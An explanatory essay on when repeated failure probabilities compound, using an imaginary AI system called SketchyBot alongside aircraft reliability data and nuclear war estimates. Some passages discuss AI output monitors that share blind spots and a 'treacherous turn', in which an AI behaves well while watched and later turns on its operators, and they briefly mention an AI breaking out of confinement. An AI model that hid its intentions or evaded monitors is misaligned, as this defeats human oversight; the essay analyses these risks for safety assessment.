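# When repeated risks can be treated as independent: failure probabilities across time and across queries

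## What does a repeated-risk argument assume?

A repeated-risk argument derives a long-run probability of failure from the probability of failure in a single trial. A trial is one unit of exposure to the risk, such as a month of operation, a query to an AI system or one step of a longer task. Engineers reason this way about pumps and aircraft parts, insurers about floods, and writers on AI safety about systems that might do serious harm. A short calculation can turn a small risk per trial into a very large long-run risk, but whether the calculation is valid depends on how the trials are related.

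David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, once made a repeated-risk argument about an imaginary AI system called SketchyBot. Suppose that each month of running SketchyBot carries a 5% chance of destroying the world. The chance of surviving one month is then 0.95, and the chance of surviving sixty is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so running SketchyBot for five years carries about a 95% chance of catastrophe. Krueger applied the same reasoning to copies running side by side, so that sixty copies running for one month would be as dangerous as one copy running for sixty months. He later withdrew the argument. The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying the monthly probabilities needs to be justified.

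The 5% is invented for the example, but real figures are not much firmer. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often fall back on their best guesses. A guess like "5% a month" can mean at least three things: the chance of disaster in the first month, in some month picked in advance (the 37th, say), or in the coming month for a system that has behaved well so far. Krueger's calculation treats all of these as the same number, and most of its possible errors come from doing so.

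### Deriving the formula

SketchyBot can destroy the world only once, which makes it awkward to talk about the chance of failure in month 37. It helps to picture a list, complete before anyone switches the system on, that marks every month in which the system would cause a catastrophe if it were still running. The list can carry several marks, or none. A month "fails" if it has a mark. Write p for the chance that a given month fails and n for the number of months. The derivation takes four steps:

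1. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the chance of no failure in n trials.
2. The chance of no failure is the chance that trial 1 is safe, times the chance that trial 2 is safe given that trial 1 was, times the chance that trial 3 is safe given that trials 1 and 2 were, and so on up to n. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any events whatever.
3. If the trials are independent, the "given that" clauses make no difference. The product becomes the plain chance that trial 1 is safe, times the plain chance that trial 2 is safe, and so on.
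4. If every trial also has the same chance of failure p, each factor is 1 − p, the product is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is **1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**.

The argument assumes independence at step 3 and a constant p at step 4. People tend to accept these together, but they are separate assumptions, and a failure of independence can change the answer far more than a varying p usually does. Suppose that SketchyBot's months are independent but alternate between no risk and a 10% risk, so that the average is still 5%. The five-year figure is then 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8%, against 95.4% for a steady 5%. As long as the months are independent, uneven rates with the same average can only raise the figure, and moderate unevenness barely changes it.

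### Independence, conditional independence and the hazard rate

Two trials are **independent** if learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure in the other. If A is failure in the first trial and B is failure in the second, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). A fair coin that has landed heads nine times in a row still has a one-half chance of heads on the tenth toss.

With more than two trials, the condition has to hold for all of them together, not just for each pair. For example, suppose we toss two fair coins. Trial 1 fails if the first coin lands heads, trial 2 fails if the second does, and trial 3 fails if the two coins match. Each trial fails half the time, and any two of them are independent. The formula gives a 7/8 chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is 1, because the first two trials both succeed only if both coins land tails, in which case the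 coins match and trial 3 fails.

Trials are **conditionally independent** if they are independent once some fact is known. Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands tails 1% of the time and one that lands tails 99% of the time. Someone takes one out without looking and tosses it repeatedly. Anyone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the next toss from the last one. For everyone else, the first toss has a 50% chance of heads, but after one head the chance of another rises to 98%, because the coin is almost certainly the one that favours heads.

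Learning a fact can also make independent trials dependent. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, but once you know that they matched, seeing one tells you the other. Whether trials are independent therefore depends on what the person asking already knows. For AI systems, the unknown fact is often the true failure rate, and uncertainty about that rate can keep risk from compounding as it would if the trials were independent.

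The **hazard rate** is the probability of failing in the next trial given no failure so far. If tails counts as failure, a fair coin has a hazard rate of 50% on every toss, however many heads came before. The coin from the drawer also has a 50% chance of tails on any toss picked in advance, but its hazard rate drops from 50% to 2% after one head and then settles at about 1%. Over ten tosses, the chance of at least one tail is 99.9% for the fair coin but only 55% for the coin from the drawer.

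Hazard rates also give a formula that needs neither assumption. Stop the derivation at step 2 and write hₜ for the hazard rate at trial t. Each factor in the chain is then 1 − hₜ, and the chance of at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)**, or 1 − Π(1 − hₜ) for short,

where Π stands for the product over all the trials. This is always true. If hₜ is the same number p at every trial, the product collapses to (1 − p)ⁿ and the simple formula returns. The simple formula is therefore the case in which the hazard rate never changes, or, put in terms of SketchyBot, in which sixty months of good behaviour would leave the risk of the sixty-first exactly where it started.

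The simple formula requires a constant hazard rate only until the first failure, which is a slightly weaker assumption than full independence. If a system has a 5% hazard rate until its first failure and then fails on every later trial, its trials are strongly dependent, but the formula still gives the correct probability of at least one failure. Later trials affect the number of failures and the repair of the damage, but not whether a failure happens at all.

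Many hazard rates are not steady. People who operate large software services expect that if new hardware or new code is going to fail, it will fail early. If SketchyBot has a 5% hazard rate in its first month and 0.1% in each month after that, its five-year risk is about 10%. Compounding the first month's rate over all five years would give about 95%, roughly nine times the actual risk.

We can also use the general formula to check people's guesses. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 5% for the first month and 20% for the full five years. These estimates are consistent, even though compounding 5% a month would give a much higher total. They imply a risk of about 0.3% a month for a system that survives its first month, and the expert can say whether that sounds right. Some people would rather skip the monthly figure and estimate the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous during its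 planned life, because they think people have better intuitions about that question. This has some merit, but a total doesn't show when the danger comes, which matters to anyone who plans to run a system only briefly or hopes to use a quiet early period to prepare.

### How much dependence can matter

If p stays at 5% for every month but the months can depend on one another in any way, how far can the five-year figure move?

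The chance of at least one failure cannot be lower than p, because the first month alone has that chance of failing. It also cannot be higher than the sum of the monthly chances, np, because that sum counts every way of failing, some more than once. This upper limit is called Boole's inequality, or the union bound. Since no probability exceeds 1, the chance lies between p and the smaller of 1 and np. For SketchyBot, np is 60 × 5%, or 3, so the upper limit is 1, and a 5% monthly risk is compatible with any five-year risk from 5% to 100%.

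Both ends are attainable. For the low end, suppose a single roll of a twenty-sided die, made before the first month, decides the whole period. If it lands on 1, every month fails, and otherwise none does. Each month has a 5% chance of failing, and so does the whole period. The die is a *shared cause*, one fact or event that makes several trials fail together. The hazard rate is 5% in the first month and zero after that.

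For the high end, imagine a shuffled deck of nineteen ordinary cards and a joker, dealt one card a month, with the joker marking a failure. Before any cards are dealt, each month has a 5% chance of failure. But the hazard rate rises with each ordinary card, from 1/20 to 1/19 to 1/18, and reaches 1 in the twentieth month if the joker has not yet appeared. Dealing the same twenty cards in the same order three times covers sixty months, with a 5% chance of failure in each month and certain failure overall. Something similar happens when a user works through a fixed list of questions without repeating any, and the system is bound to fail on one of them.

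| Months at 5% each | One shared roll | Independent months | Dealt cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9.75% | 10% |
| 12 | 5% | 46% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% | 100% |

So independence is not the worst case, although people sometimes present it as the cautious choice. The ceiling is at most about 1.6 times the independent figure for any p and n, and the gap is widest when np is close to 1, as in the twenty-month row. The error can be much larger in the other direction, because the independent figure can be too high by a factor of nearly n if the trials share a cause.

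The lopsidedness is most extreme for rare failures. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query and receives a thousand queries. Independence gives a 0.09995% chance of any failure, which is practically the same as the ceiling, np, of 0.1%. The floor, p, is 0.0001%. An analyst who only wants a safe upper limit can therefore use np without assuming anything about dependence, provided that p is right for each trial, but a realistic estimate requires knowing how the trials depend on one another.

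### "Any fails" and "all fail"

So far we have asked whether anything fails. If we ask instead whether *everything* fails, the error from assuming independence changes direction.

The average number of failures explains why. With sixty months at 5% each, the list has three marks on average, however the months depend on each other. With the dealt cards, it always has exactly three. With the shared roll, it has none nineteen times out of twenty and sixty the other time. Independent months fall between these cases, usually with a handful of marks. When failures cluster, fewer of the possible histories contain any failure, but those that do contain many, so the average stays the same. The chance that all sixty months fail is about 10⁻⁷⁸ if they are independent and 5% if a single roll decides them.

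We care whether SketchyBot would destroy the world in any of its sixty months, but for safeguards the question that matters is whether all of them fail. Suppose a company runs three monitors over an AI system's output, each of which misses 5% of harmful actions, and harm gets through only if all three miss it. If the monitors are independent, 0.05³ of harmful actions get through, or one in 8,000. If they share a blind spot and always miss the same actions, one in twenty gets through, which is 400 times as many. A company that assumed independence everywhere could easily overestimate the risk of disaster over the sixty months and greatly underestimate the risk of harm getting past its monitors.

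Safety engineers often draw this kind of defence as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses how such models differ from the one in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's taxonomy of existential risk from AI, and warns more generally about the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. Multiplying the miss rates is valid if each is conditional on the earlier monitors having missed, as in step 2 of the derivation. The second monitor's rate must therefore be measured on the actions that the first one missed, which are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions when tested alone, but the second misses 60% of those that get past the first, and the third misses 80% of what remains. Then 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 2.4%, of harmful actions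 get past all three.

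## When does uncertainty about a system stop its risk from compounding?

Krueger withdrew the SketchyBot argument when he noticed that a 5% risk can express ignorance about the system as well as chance, and that this ignorance does not compound from month to month. **Epistemic uncertainty** is uncertainty about which model of a thing is true. **Aleatory uncertainty** is the chance that remains even if you have the right model. In Krueger's example, uncertainty about whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time is epistemic, and enough tosses will remove it. Uncertainty about the next toss of a coin you know is fair is aleatory, and more tosses won't reduce it.

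Engineers who assess risk use the same pair of terms. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The same event can therefore fall into either category, depending on the modeller. In *Why Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician Spiegelhalter (2024) describes how he asks people for the probability that a coin will land heads, then flips it, peeks, covers it up and asks again. Most people grudgingly repeat "50–50", although the coin has landed and the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance of the result. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, which shows that even their first answer depended on trusting him.

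### Krueger's correction

Suppose SketchyBot is either completely safe or so dangerous that running it for even a day destroys everything. If you give the second possibility a 5% probability, then running SketchyBot for a day carries a 5% risk, and so does running it for five years. Anyone still alive after the first day can conclude that SketchyBot is safe, so the original calculation was wrong to count the same 5% sixty times.

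Krueger thought that a real estimate of 5% would combine both kinds of uncertainty by averaging over all the models a person considers possible, weighted by their probability. He first concluded that his old formula was valid only if the 5% was purely aleatory. One commenter showed that the formula can fail even then. If a system has a 5% chance of turning out unaligned with human interests, and its values stay fixed from the moment someone turns it on, then running it for a decade is no more dangerous than running it for a month, even if the 5% is pure chance. Krueger agreed, and suggested that chance was necessary for compounding but not sufficient. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that it was even necessary, because a system with no randomness can still fail when it meets new inputs.

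Whether risk compounds depends on whether one unknown fact decides all the trials or each trial has its own unknown. The epistemic and aleatory labels do not settle this. Popular definitions of the two terms also contradict each other, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the confusion to a two-way split that is too coarse for all the quantities machine-learning researchers want to distinguish. For a repeated risk, it is clearer to ask whether the trials are independent.

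The early failures that operators expect from new software fall between the two extremes. If SketchyBot's hazard rate starts at 5% and halves every month, its total risk never exceeds 9.7%, however long it runs. Such a decline is partly epistemic. The new code either contains a fatal bug on a commonly used path or it doesn't, and a few days of ordinary traffic will usually reveal which.

The same reasoning applies to copies. Sixty copies of one SketchyBot share its values, so if those values are safe in one copy they are safe in all of them, and running the copies side by side leaves the total at 5%. Sixty different systems from unrelated training runs, each with its own 5% chance of coming out unaligned, are another matter. The chance that at least one is unaligned is about 95%, although no single system grows more dangerous with time. A company could be right that the risk from its own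 system does not compound while the risk from the whole industry does. (If the companies all use the same flawed training method, their systems share a cause too, and the industry figure comes down again.)

Uncertainty about a system can also raise the estimated risk. Someone certain that SketchyBot's values are fixed at switch-on would put the five-year risk at 5%. If they then gave a 10% probability to a model in which the system has a fresh 5% chance of turning on us every month, their estimate would rise to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95.4%, or about 14%. The first-month risk is 5% in both models, so looking at that figure alone would not reveal the increase.

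### De Finetti's theorem

A system may have a constant failure rate that nobody knows. This case falls between a risk that is settled once and a risk with a known monthly rate. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1931 that many situations can be described this way.

His result assumes that, for any list marking the months in which SketchyBot fails, you consider every reordering exactly as probable as the original. The months are then *exchangeable* for you. A lone failure is as likely in month 3 as in month 50, and the probability of a list depends only on how many failures it marks.

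De Finetti proved that if an endless sequence of trials is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if the trials had been produced in two stages. First, something picks a failure rate θ from a probability distribution. Then the trials run independently, each failing with probability θ. The chance of any particular sequence with k failures in n trials is the average of

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over that distribution. The result is a *mixture*, an average over several possible failure rates, weighted by how probable each is. Like tosses of the coin from the drawer, the trials are only conditionally independent, and θ is the fact that makes them so.

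Exchangeable trials are easy to confuse with independent ones because order makes no difference in either case. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an essay on de Finetti, illustrates the difference with an urn of marbles. If the draws were independent, a hundred red marbles in a row would give you no information about the next one. But people who see mostly red come to expect more red, and exchangeability allows for this. An analyst who multiplies SketchyBot's monthly risks as if they were independent has, probably without meaning to, ruled out learning anything from its record.

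Spiegelhalter thinks we needn't decide whether the unknown rate θ really exists. He finds it remarkable that a purely subjective judgement about order obliges us to act as if objective chances drove events. Costa (2026) objects to this "as if" reading in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, arguing that de Finetti rejected the idea that probability is an objective property of the world, not probability itself. The calculation is the same either way, but the dispute has some bearing on SketchyBot. Nobody will ever observe the long-run frequency with which it destroys the world, so a distribution over its "true rate" can only describe someone's beliefs.

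The theorem applies only to exchangeable sequences that could continue forever. Draws from the deck with one joker are exchangeable, because the joker is equally likely to be in any position, but the deck is finite and the hazard rate rises with every ordinary card. A mixture of constant rates can't produce a rising hazard rate, because under a mixture a safe trial is either evidence for a lower rate or no evidence at all. A short stretch of a very long exchangeable sequence is still nearly a mixture, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the length of the stretch divided by the length of the whole sequence.

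The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the order of the months doesn't matter. That assumption fails if SketchyBot receives an update in month 20, gains access to new tools, or acquires users who have learned to manipulate it. The theorem covers a system whose rate we don't know, as long as the system and its circumstances stay the same.

### Survival when the rate is unknown

If SketchyBot's rate is either 0% or 10% a month, with equal probability, its first-month risk is 5%. Its five-year risk is half of 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 49.9%. This is about half what it would be if the months were independent and alternated between those two rates, because the same unknown rate applies to every month.

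The survival probability (1 − θ)ⁿ is a convex function of the rate θ, meaning its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average survival probability over any distribution of θ is therefore at least as large as the survival probability at the average rate. So if the rate is constant but unknown, compounding its average can overstate the long-run risk but never understate it.

To see by how much, we need a distribution for θ. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b). You can think of a and b, loosely, as the numbers of failures and safe trials that someone's prior knowledge is worth. A large a + b describes a person who is fairly sure of the rate, and a small one describes a person who could believe almost anything. The survival probability follows in four steps:

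1. If the rate is θ, the chance of n safe trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ.
2. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − θ)ⁿ gives a new expression proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹. This is the shape of Beta(a, b + n), so n safe trials simply add n to b.
3. The chance that the next trial fails is the mean of the new distribution. The hazard rate after n safe trials is therefore **a/(a + b + n)**, which falls with every safe trial.
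4. One minus the hazard rate gives the chance of surviving each trial, and the product of these gives the chance of surviving all n:

**S(n) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)**

When n is large, this product is close to n⁻ᵃ times the constant Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is because the hazard rate at trial k is close to a/k when k is large, and the sum of a/k over n trials grows like a × log n. Survival therefore falls as a power law, far more slowly than the exponential decline of (1 − p)ⁿ. For any large n, running the system ten times as long divides the chance of survival by roughly 10ᵃ.

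The first of two examples with a mean monthly failure rate of 5% is Beta(1, 19), which describes a moderately firm view. The median rate is 3.6%, and there is about a 14% chance that the rate is above 10%. The probability of surviving n months is the product 19/20 × 20/21 × ... × (18 + n)/(19 + n). Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves S(n) = 19/(19 + n). Survival over 60 months is 19/79, or 24%. After twelve safe months, the chance of failure in the next month is 1/(20 + 12), or 1/32, down from 1/20.

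The second, Beta(0.05, 0.95), describes someone who thinks SketchyBot is probably either very safe or very dangerous. Half of the probability lies on rates below one in a million a month, and about 4% on rates above one in two. The probability of surviving 60 months is 79%.

| What is known about the monthly rate | Risk in month 1 | Risk in month 13, after 12 safe months | Risk over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
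| Settled once: 0% or 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 3.1% | 76% |
| Known to be 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The four rows are ordered by a + b, which is 1 in the second row and 20 in the third. As a + b shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to rates of 0% and 100%, which gives the first row. As it grows without limit, the distribution concentrates at 5%, which gives the last row. Knowing only that someone puts the monthly risk at 5% is therefore not enough to choose between a five-year risk of 5% and one of 95%. We would also need to know how much a few months without a failure would change their estimate. Lohn makes a related argument about AI risk assessment in general, that analysts need not limit themselves to asking experts for probabilities.

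When a risk is repeated, variation in the underlying chance of failure can largely determine the cumulative risk. In many other statistical problems, ignoring such variation does little harm. Spiegelhalter discusses a trial of the steroid dexamethasone for COVID-19, where the standard analysis assumed that all the patients in a group had the same underlying chance of survival. Their chances obviously differed, but the drug's effect was so strong that allowing for the differences would hardly have altered the conclusion.

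In the third row, a person with a Beta(1, 19) distribution is quite uncertain about the rate and learns from every safe month, yet still faces a 76% risk over five years. Every Beta distribution implies that failure is certain eventually, because it puts no probability on a rate of exactly zero, though the wait may be very long. With Beta(0.05, 0.95), the risk over fifty years is only 30%, while a known 5% rate would leave a chance of survival of about four in a hundred trillion. The risk levels off below 100% only if the hazard rate falls fast enough, as in the halving example, or if there is some real probability that the system is completely safe. Krueger assumed the second condition when he included a lucky world, and his conclusion depended on it.

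### Proschan's air conditioners

Reliability engineers saw this effect in hardware long before anyone applied it to AI. Their data often showed failure rates falling over time, which was surprising because machines wear out. In 1963 Frank Proschan offered an explanation, using data on air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 aeroplanes.

Lindqvist (2006) retraces Proschan's analysis in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*. Proschan first tested each plane for a trend in the times between its failures and found no significant trend when he combined the results. He judged that each plane's intervals fitted an exponential distribution, which a constant hazard rate produces in continuous time. Then he pooled the intervals from all the planes and applied a test that is sensitive to a falling failure rate. If all the planes had shared one constant rate, a result as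 extreme as his would have had a probability of only 0.007. The planes had different rates, and pooling their intervals had created a decline that no individual plane showed.

Suppose one plane's air conditioner fails every 50 hours on average and another's every 200, each at a constant rate, and we pool equal numbers of intervals between failures from both. Just after a repair, the pooled failure rate is the average of the two, 1.25% per hour. Most of the intervals that last 100 hours come from the more reliable air conditioner, because the other has usually failed by then. The pooled rate therefore falls to about 0.77% per hour by 100 hours, even though each air conditioner's own rate stays the same.

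*On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) lists the data for one of the real planes, number 7912. The thirty intervals range from 1 hour to 261, with an average of about 60. A statistical test in the paper did not reject a constant rate, but the fit is loose. The median interval is about 22 hours, whereas a constant rate with the same average would give a median of about 41. Thirty intervals are not many for judging whether a rate is constant.

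Lindqvist also reports a later reanalysis of the whole fleet, using a model that allows for both differences between planes and ageing. It supports Proschan's main conclusion, since the standard deviation of the planes' failure rates was about a third of the average. But it also showed that an air conditioner's failure rate rose by about 12% with each doubling of the plane's age, a slight trend that Proschan's tests had missed (p = 0.022). The pooled intervals suggested falling risk, although the individual machines were, if anything, slowly getting worse. In general, mixing items with different failure rates can make the overall rate fall even when every item's rate is rising.

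*Beta Survival Models* (2019) presents evidence that this kind of variation matters beyond aircraft, in a variety of real datasets on the time until some event. The mathematics is the same whether the different rates belong to different machines or to different theories about one machine, which is why the air conditioner example is relevant to SketchyBot.

Proschan could compare the records of 17 planes, but with a single system, as Lindqvist points out, it isn't really possible to distinguish an unknown rate from a rate that depends on the system's own past. Suppose SketchyBot's hazard rate seems to fall over a year. The rate may have been low all along and we are only now finding out, or each month of operation may make the next one safer because the operators learn to handle the system. The two explanations can give identical forecasts for that copy in that office, but they give different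 forecasts for a new copy with new operators. The new copy would have the same low rate under the first explanation and start again at 5% under the second.

### When survival is weak evidence

A record without failures reduces the estimated risk only to the extent that a dangerous system would probably have failed by now. In Krueger's unlucky world, SketchyBot kills everyone on the first day, so surviving one day rules that world out. Many people who worry about AI have in mind nearly the opposite case, a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak or closely watched and turns on its operators once it can succeed. Krueger raised this possibility himself. He thought an absence of visible danger was some evidence that an advanced system was safe, but not strong evidence.

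We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a period without incident should lower the probability that a system is dangerous. Suppose you give a 5% probability to SketchyBot being dangerous, and you think a dangerous SketchyBot would have a 90% chance of getting through its first year without incident. After a quiet year, the probability that it is dangerous is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95), or about 4.5%, which is only half a percentage point lower. If a dangerous SketchyBot were certain to wait more than a year before causing an incident, a quiet year would not lower the probability at all.

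The treacherous turn undermines only one of the two claims in Krueger's correction. If catastrophe depends only on whether SketchyBot's values are bad, and the chance of that is 5%, then the total risk is at most 5%, whether a bad system strikes on the first day or in the fourth year. The risk therefore still doesn't compound. Krueger's other claim, that survivors can relax, fails because a bad system might wait, in which case the full 5% may still lie ahead of them.

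If a system can wait before striking, its first-month risk can also understate its total risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that SketchyBot strikes in its first month, a 20% chance that it is hostile but will wait for at least a year, and a 75% chance that it is safe. The first-month risk is 5%, as before, but the total can reach 25%. Surviving the first month raises the probability that SketchyBot is hostile and waiting from 20% to 21%, because it rules out an early strike. If we had put a Beta distribution on the monthly rate, our estimate would have fallen all year while the real danger stayed the same. The calculation would be correct, but it assumes that the months are exchangeable, which is false for a system that waits.

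The same caution applies to a system that has no hidden plan but has lacked the opportunity to do harm. Twelve months without harm in a sealed test environment are good evidence about a thirteenth month there. If the operators then connect the system to the internet, the next month is a different kind of trial.

### Estimating a total or a rate

Even after his correction, Krueger put a lot of weight on models in which an AI system is not dangerous by default but has a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous in each second it runs. It might break out of its confinement, have some critical insight about the world, or develop an internal process with goals of its own. These are the models in which something like the last row of the table could be true.

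Shah preferred to skip the rate and estimate the chance that the system *ever* becomes dangerous during its planned life. Although he didn't mention it, estimating the total directly also avoids having to choose between the rows of the table. Someone whose view is "probably fine, but perhaps one chance in five that something goes badly wrong over five years" can give that answer without knowing what a Beta distribution is.

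Krueger had three reasons for keeping a rate per unit of time. The first was that many AI systems could eventually become dangerous, but not on any reasonable timescale. For such a system, the chance that it "ever" fails may be close to 1 and of little practical interest. Shah's version avoids this problem as long as people keep the operating time in mind, but they can easily forget it when the question contains "ever".

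The second reason was that we might want to run a potentially dangerous system for a limited period. The rate is useful here. All four rows of the table have the same first-month risk, so for a one-month run it makes no difference which of them is right. When the rate is unknown, more of the risk falls early. With Beta(0.05, 0.95), the first month is a sixtieth of the five years but accounts for 5 of the 21 percentage points of risk, or nearly a quarter. Stopping early therefore avoids much less of the risk than it would if the risk were spread evenly.

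No mixture of constant rates puts most of its risk far in the future, because its hazard rate never rises. Krueger's third reason, that we can hope to be better prepared if most of the risk arrives far in the future, therefore doesn't apply to such a mixture. Anyone who expects the risk to increase over time must think that something will change, either in the system or in the world around it.

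## Does a yearly risk add up over decades?

Nuclear war is the standard example of a yearly risk that people compound over decades. It is a harder case than Proschan's air conditioners because we have only one world to observe. Arsenals, alliances and leaders also keep changing, so we can't assume that the order of the years doesn't matter.

### Hellman's nuclear roulette

In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the cryptographer Martin Hellman argued that a third world war was "a mathematical certainty" as long as countries relied on nuclear deterrence. He described the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. It entered global war in 1914 and 1939, and returned to armed defence in 1918 and 1945. Because Hellman thought nuclear weapons had made another return too doubtful to count on, he treated global war as an *absorbing state*, one that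 a system can enter but never leave.

Hellman compared deterrence to repeated Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the player has a 16.7% chance of dying on the first pull, 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within twenty. With more chambers, the player would probably survive longer but would still eventually die. In *Nuclear War*, a later essay, Hellman imagined a revolver with 600 chambers, fired once a day, which has about a 5% chance of killing the player in the first month. He counted every small war, false alarm and stray missile as a pull of the trigger. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

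The simple formula above uses a constant p. If the yearly risk varies, it can stay above zero every year without making war certain, so Hellman was wrong to claim that war would be certain even if the probability varied with time. By the general formula, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the terms 1 − hₜ. As long as no single year is certain to bring war, that product is zero if the yearly risks add up to infinity and greater than zero if they add up to a finite number.

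Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, analysed a risk that shrinks every year. If it shrinks by a constant proportion, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting level. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by 2% of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the chance of war is 35% over the first century and 39% over all time. This result depends on the risk continuing to fall by the same proportion. If the first cut is 2% and each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before, the yearly risk never falls below about 0.8%, and war is eventually certain.

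Whether nuclear war is an absorbing state is also open to dispute. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* classes it as a catastrophic risk but not an existential one, which would permanently ruin humanity. This classification bears on Hellman's claim that civilisation would end, but it doesn't change the chance of at least one war, which depends only on the years before the first.

### From a yearly rate to a century

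In 2008 Hellman could find no study of how often deterrence fails, so he analysed one possible failure mechanism and got a range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. His *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) used a rougher method. He rejected 10% a year because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years of mutual deterrence. He rejected 0.1% because it would let current policies continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That left about 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Unlike the argument against 10%, which uses the historical record, the argument against 0.1% is mostly intuition, although most of the roughly 1,000 people he had informally polled shared it.

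A constant 1% annual risk of nuclear war gives a 63% chance of war within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The ends of Hellman's range give 26% and 95%. Lundgren (2013), in another paper called *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes's theorem and other statistical reasoning to estimate that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years was above 50%. That corresponds to a constant rate of just over 1% a year.

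Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%. Spread evenly over the two decades, this is about 0.25% a year, which would compound to about 22% over a century. But the experts estimated only the total risk through 2045, which doesn't imply the same yearly rate for the eight decades after that.

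Hellman grants that the past risk was "highly time-varying" and peaked during the Cuban missile crisis, but he uses a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come. A constant rate works if crises arrive at random, independently from year to year, because each future year then has the same chance of containing one and the average rate compounds normally.

Compounding the average yearly risk doesn't work if we are unsure how dangerous the world is. Suppose the yearly risk of war is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the risk over a century is the average of 9.5% and 85%, or 47%. After fifty years without a war, the estimated yearly risk would fall to about 0.6%.

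Uncertainty this large is realistic. Hellman reports that Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Kennedy's lower figure equals the total risk from about forty years at 1% a year, while Bundy's equals the risk from a single year.

### What links one year to the next

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains cumulative nuclear risk with the example of a frequent flyer who takes 100 flights in a year, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay. If the delays are independent, the flyer has a 63% chance of at least one. Independence is a reasonable assumption for flights spread over a year, because their delays have mostly separate causes, but it is less reasonable for years of nuclear peace, which have more in common.

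Arsenals, war plans and alliances can last for decades. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes the political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who thought the probability of war between America and Russia was "practically nil" because of both sides' military deployments and fear of escalation. Hellman saw the same weapons and plans as a reason to expect war. Because these conditions last, whichever view is right is probably right for many years at once. A lasting cause of unknown strength therefore has the same effect as an unknown yearly rate, making the long-run risk lower than the figure obtained by compounding the average yearly risk.

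The different routes to war within one year may also share causes. Hellman traced all the small daily risks he described to one source, the "mentality of war". *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 interrelated routes and compiles past incidents, but gives no overall probability.

A crisis over one issue can also raise the risk of a later crisis over another. During the quarrel over Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, which limits American and Russian arsenals, on the grounds that America wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on it. The treaty was due to lapse in February 2026, which would leave the two largest arsenals without limits (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025). China broke off arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

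Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette and estimated that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine, and once a year during it. If the revolver has six chambers, the yearly risk rose from about 1.1% to 17%. Four years at the wartime rate would carry as much risk as 65 years at the earlier rate.

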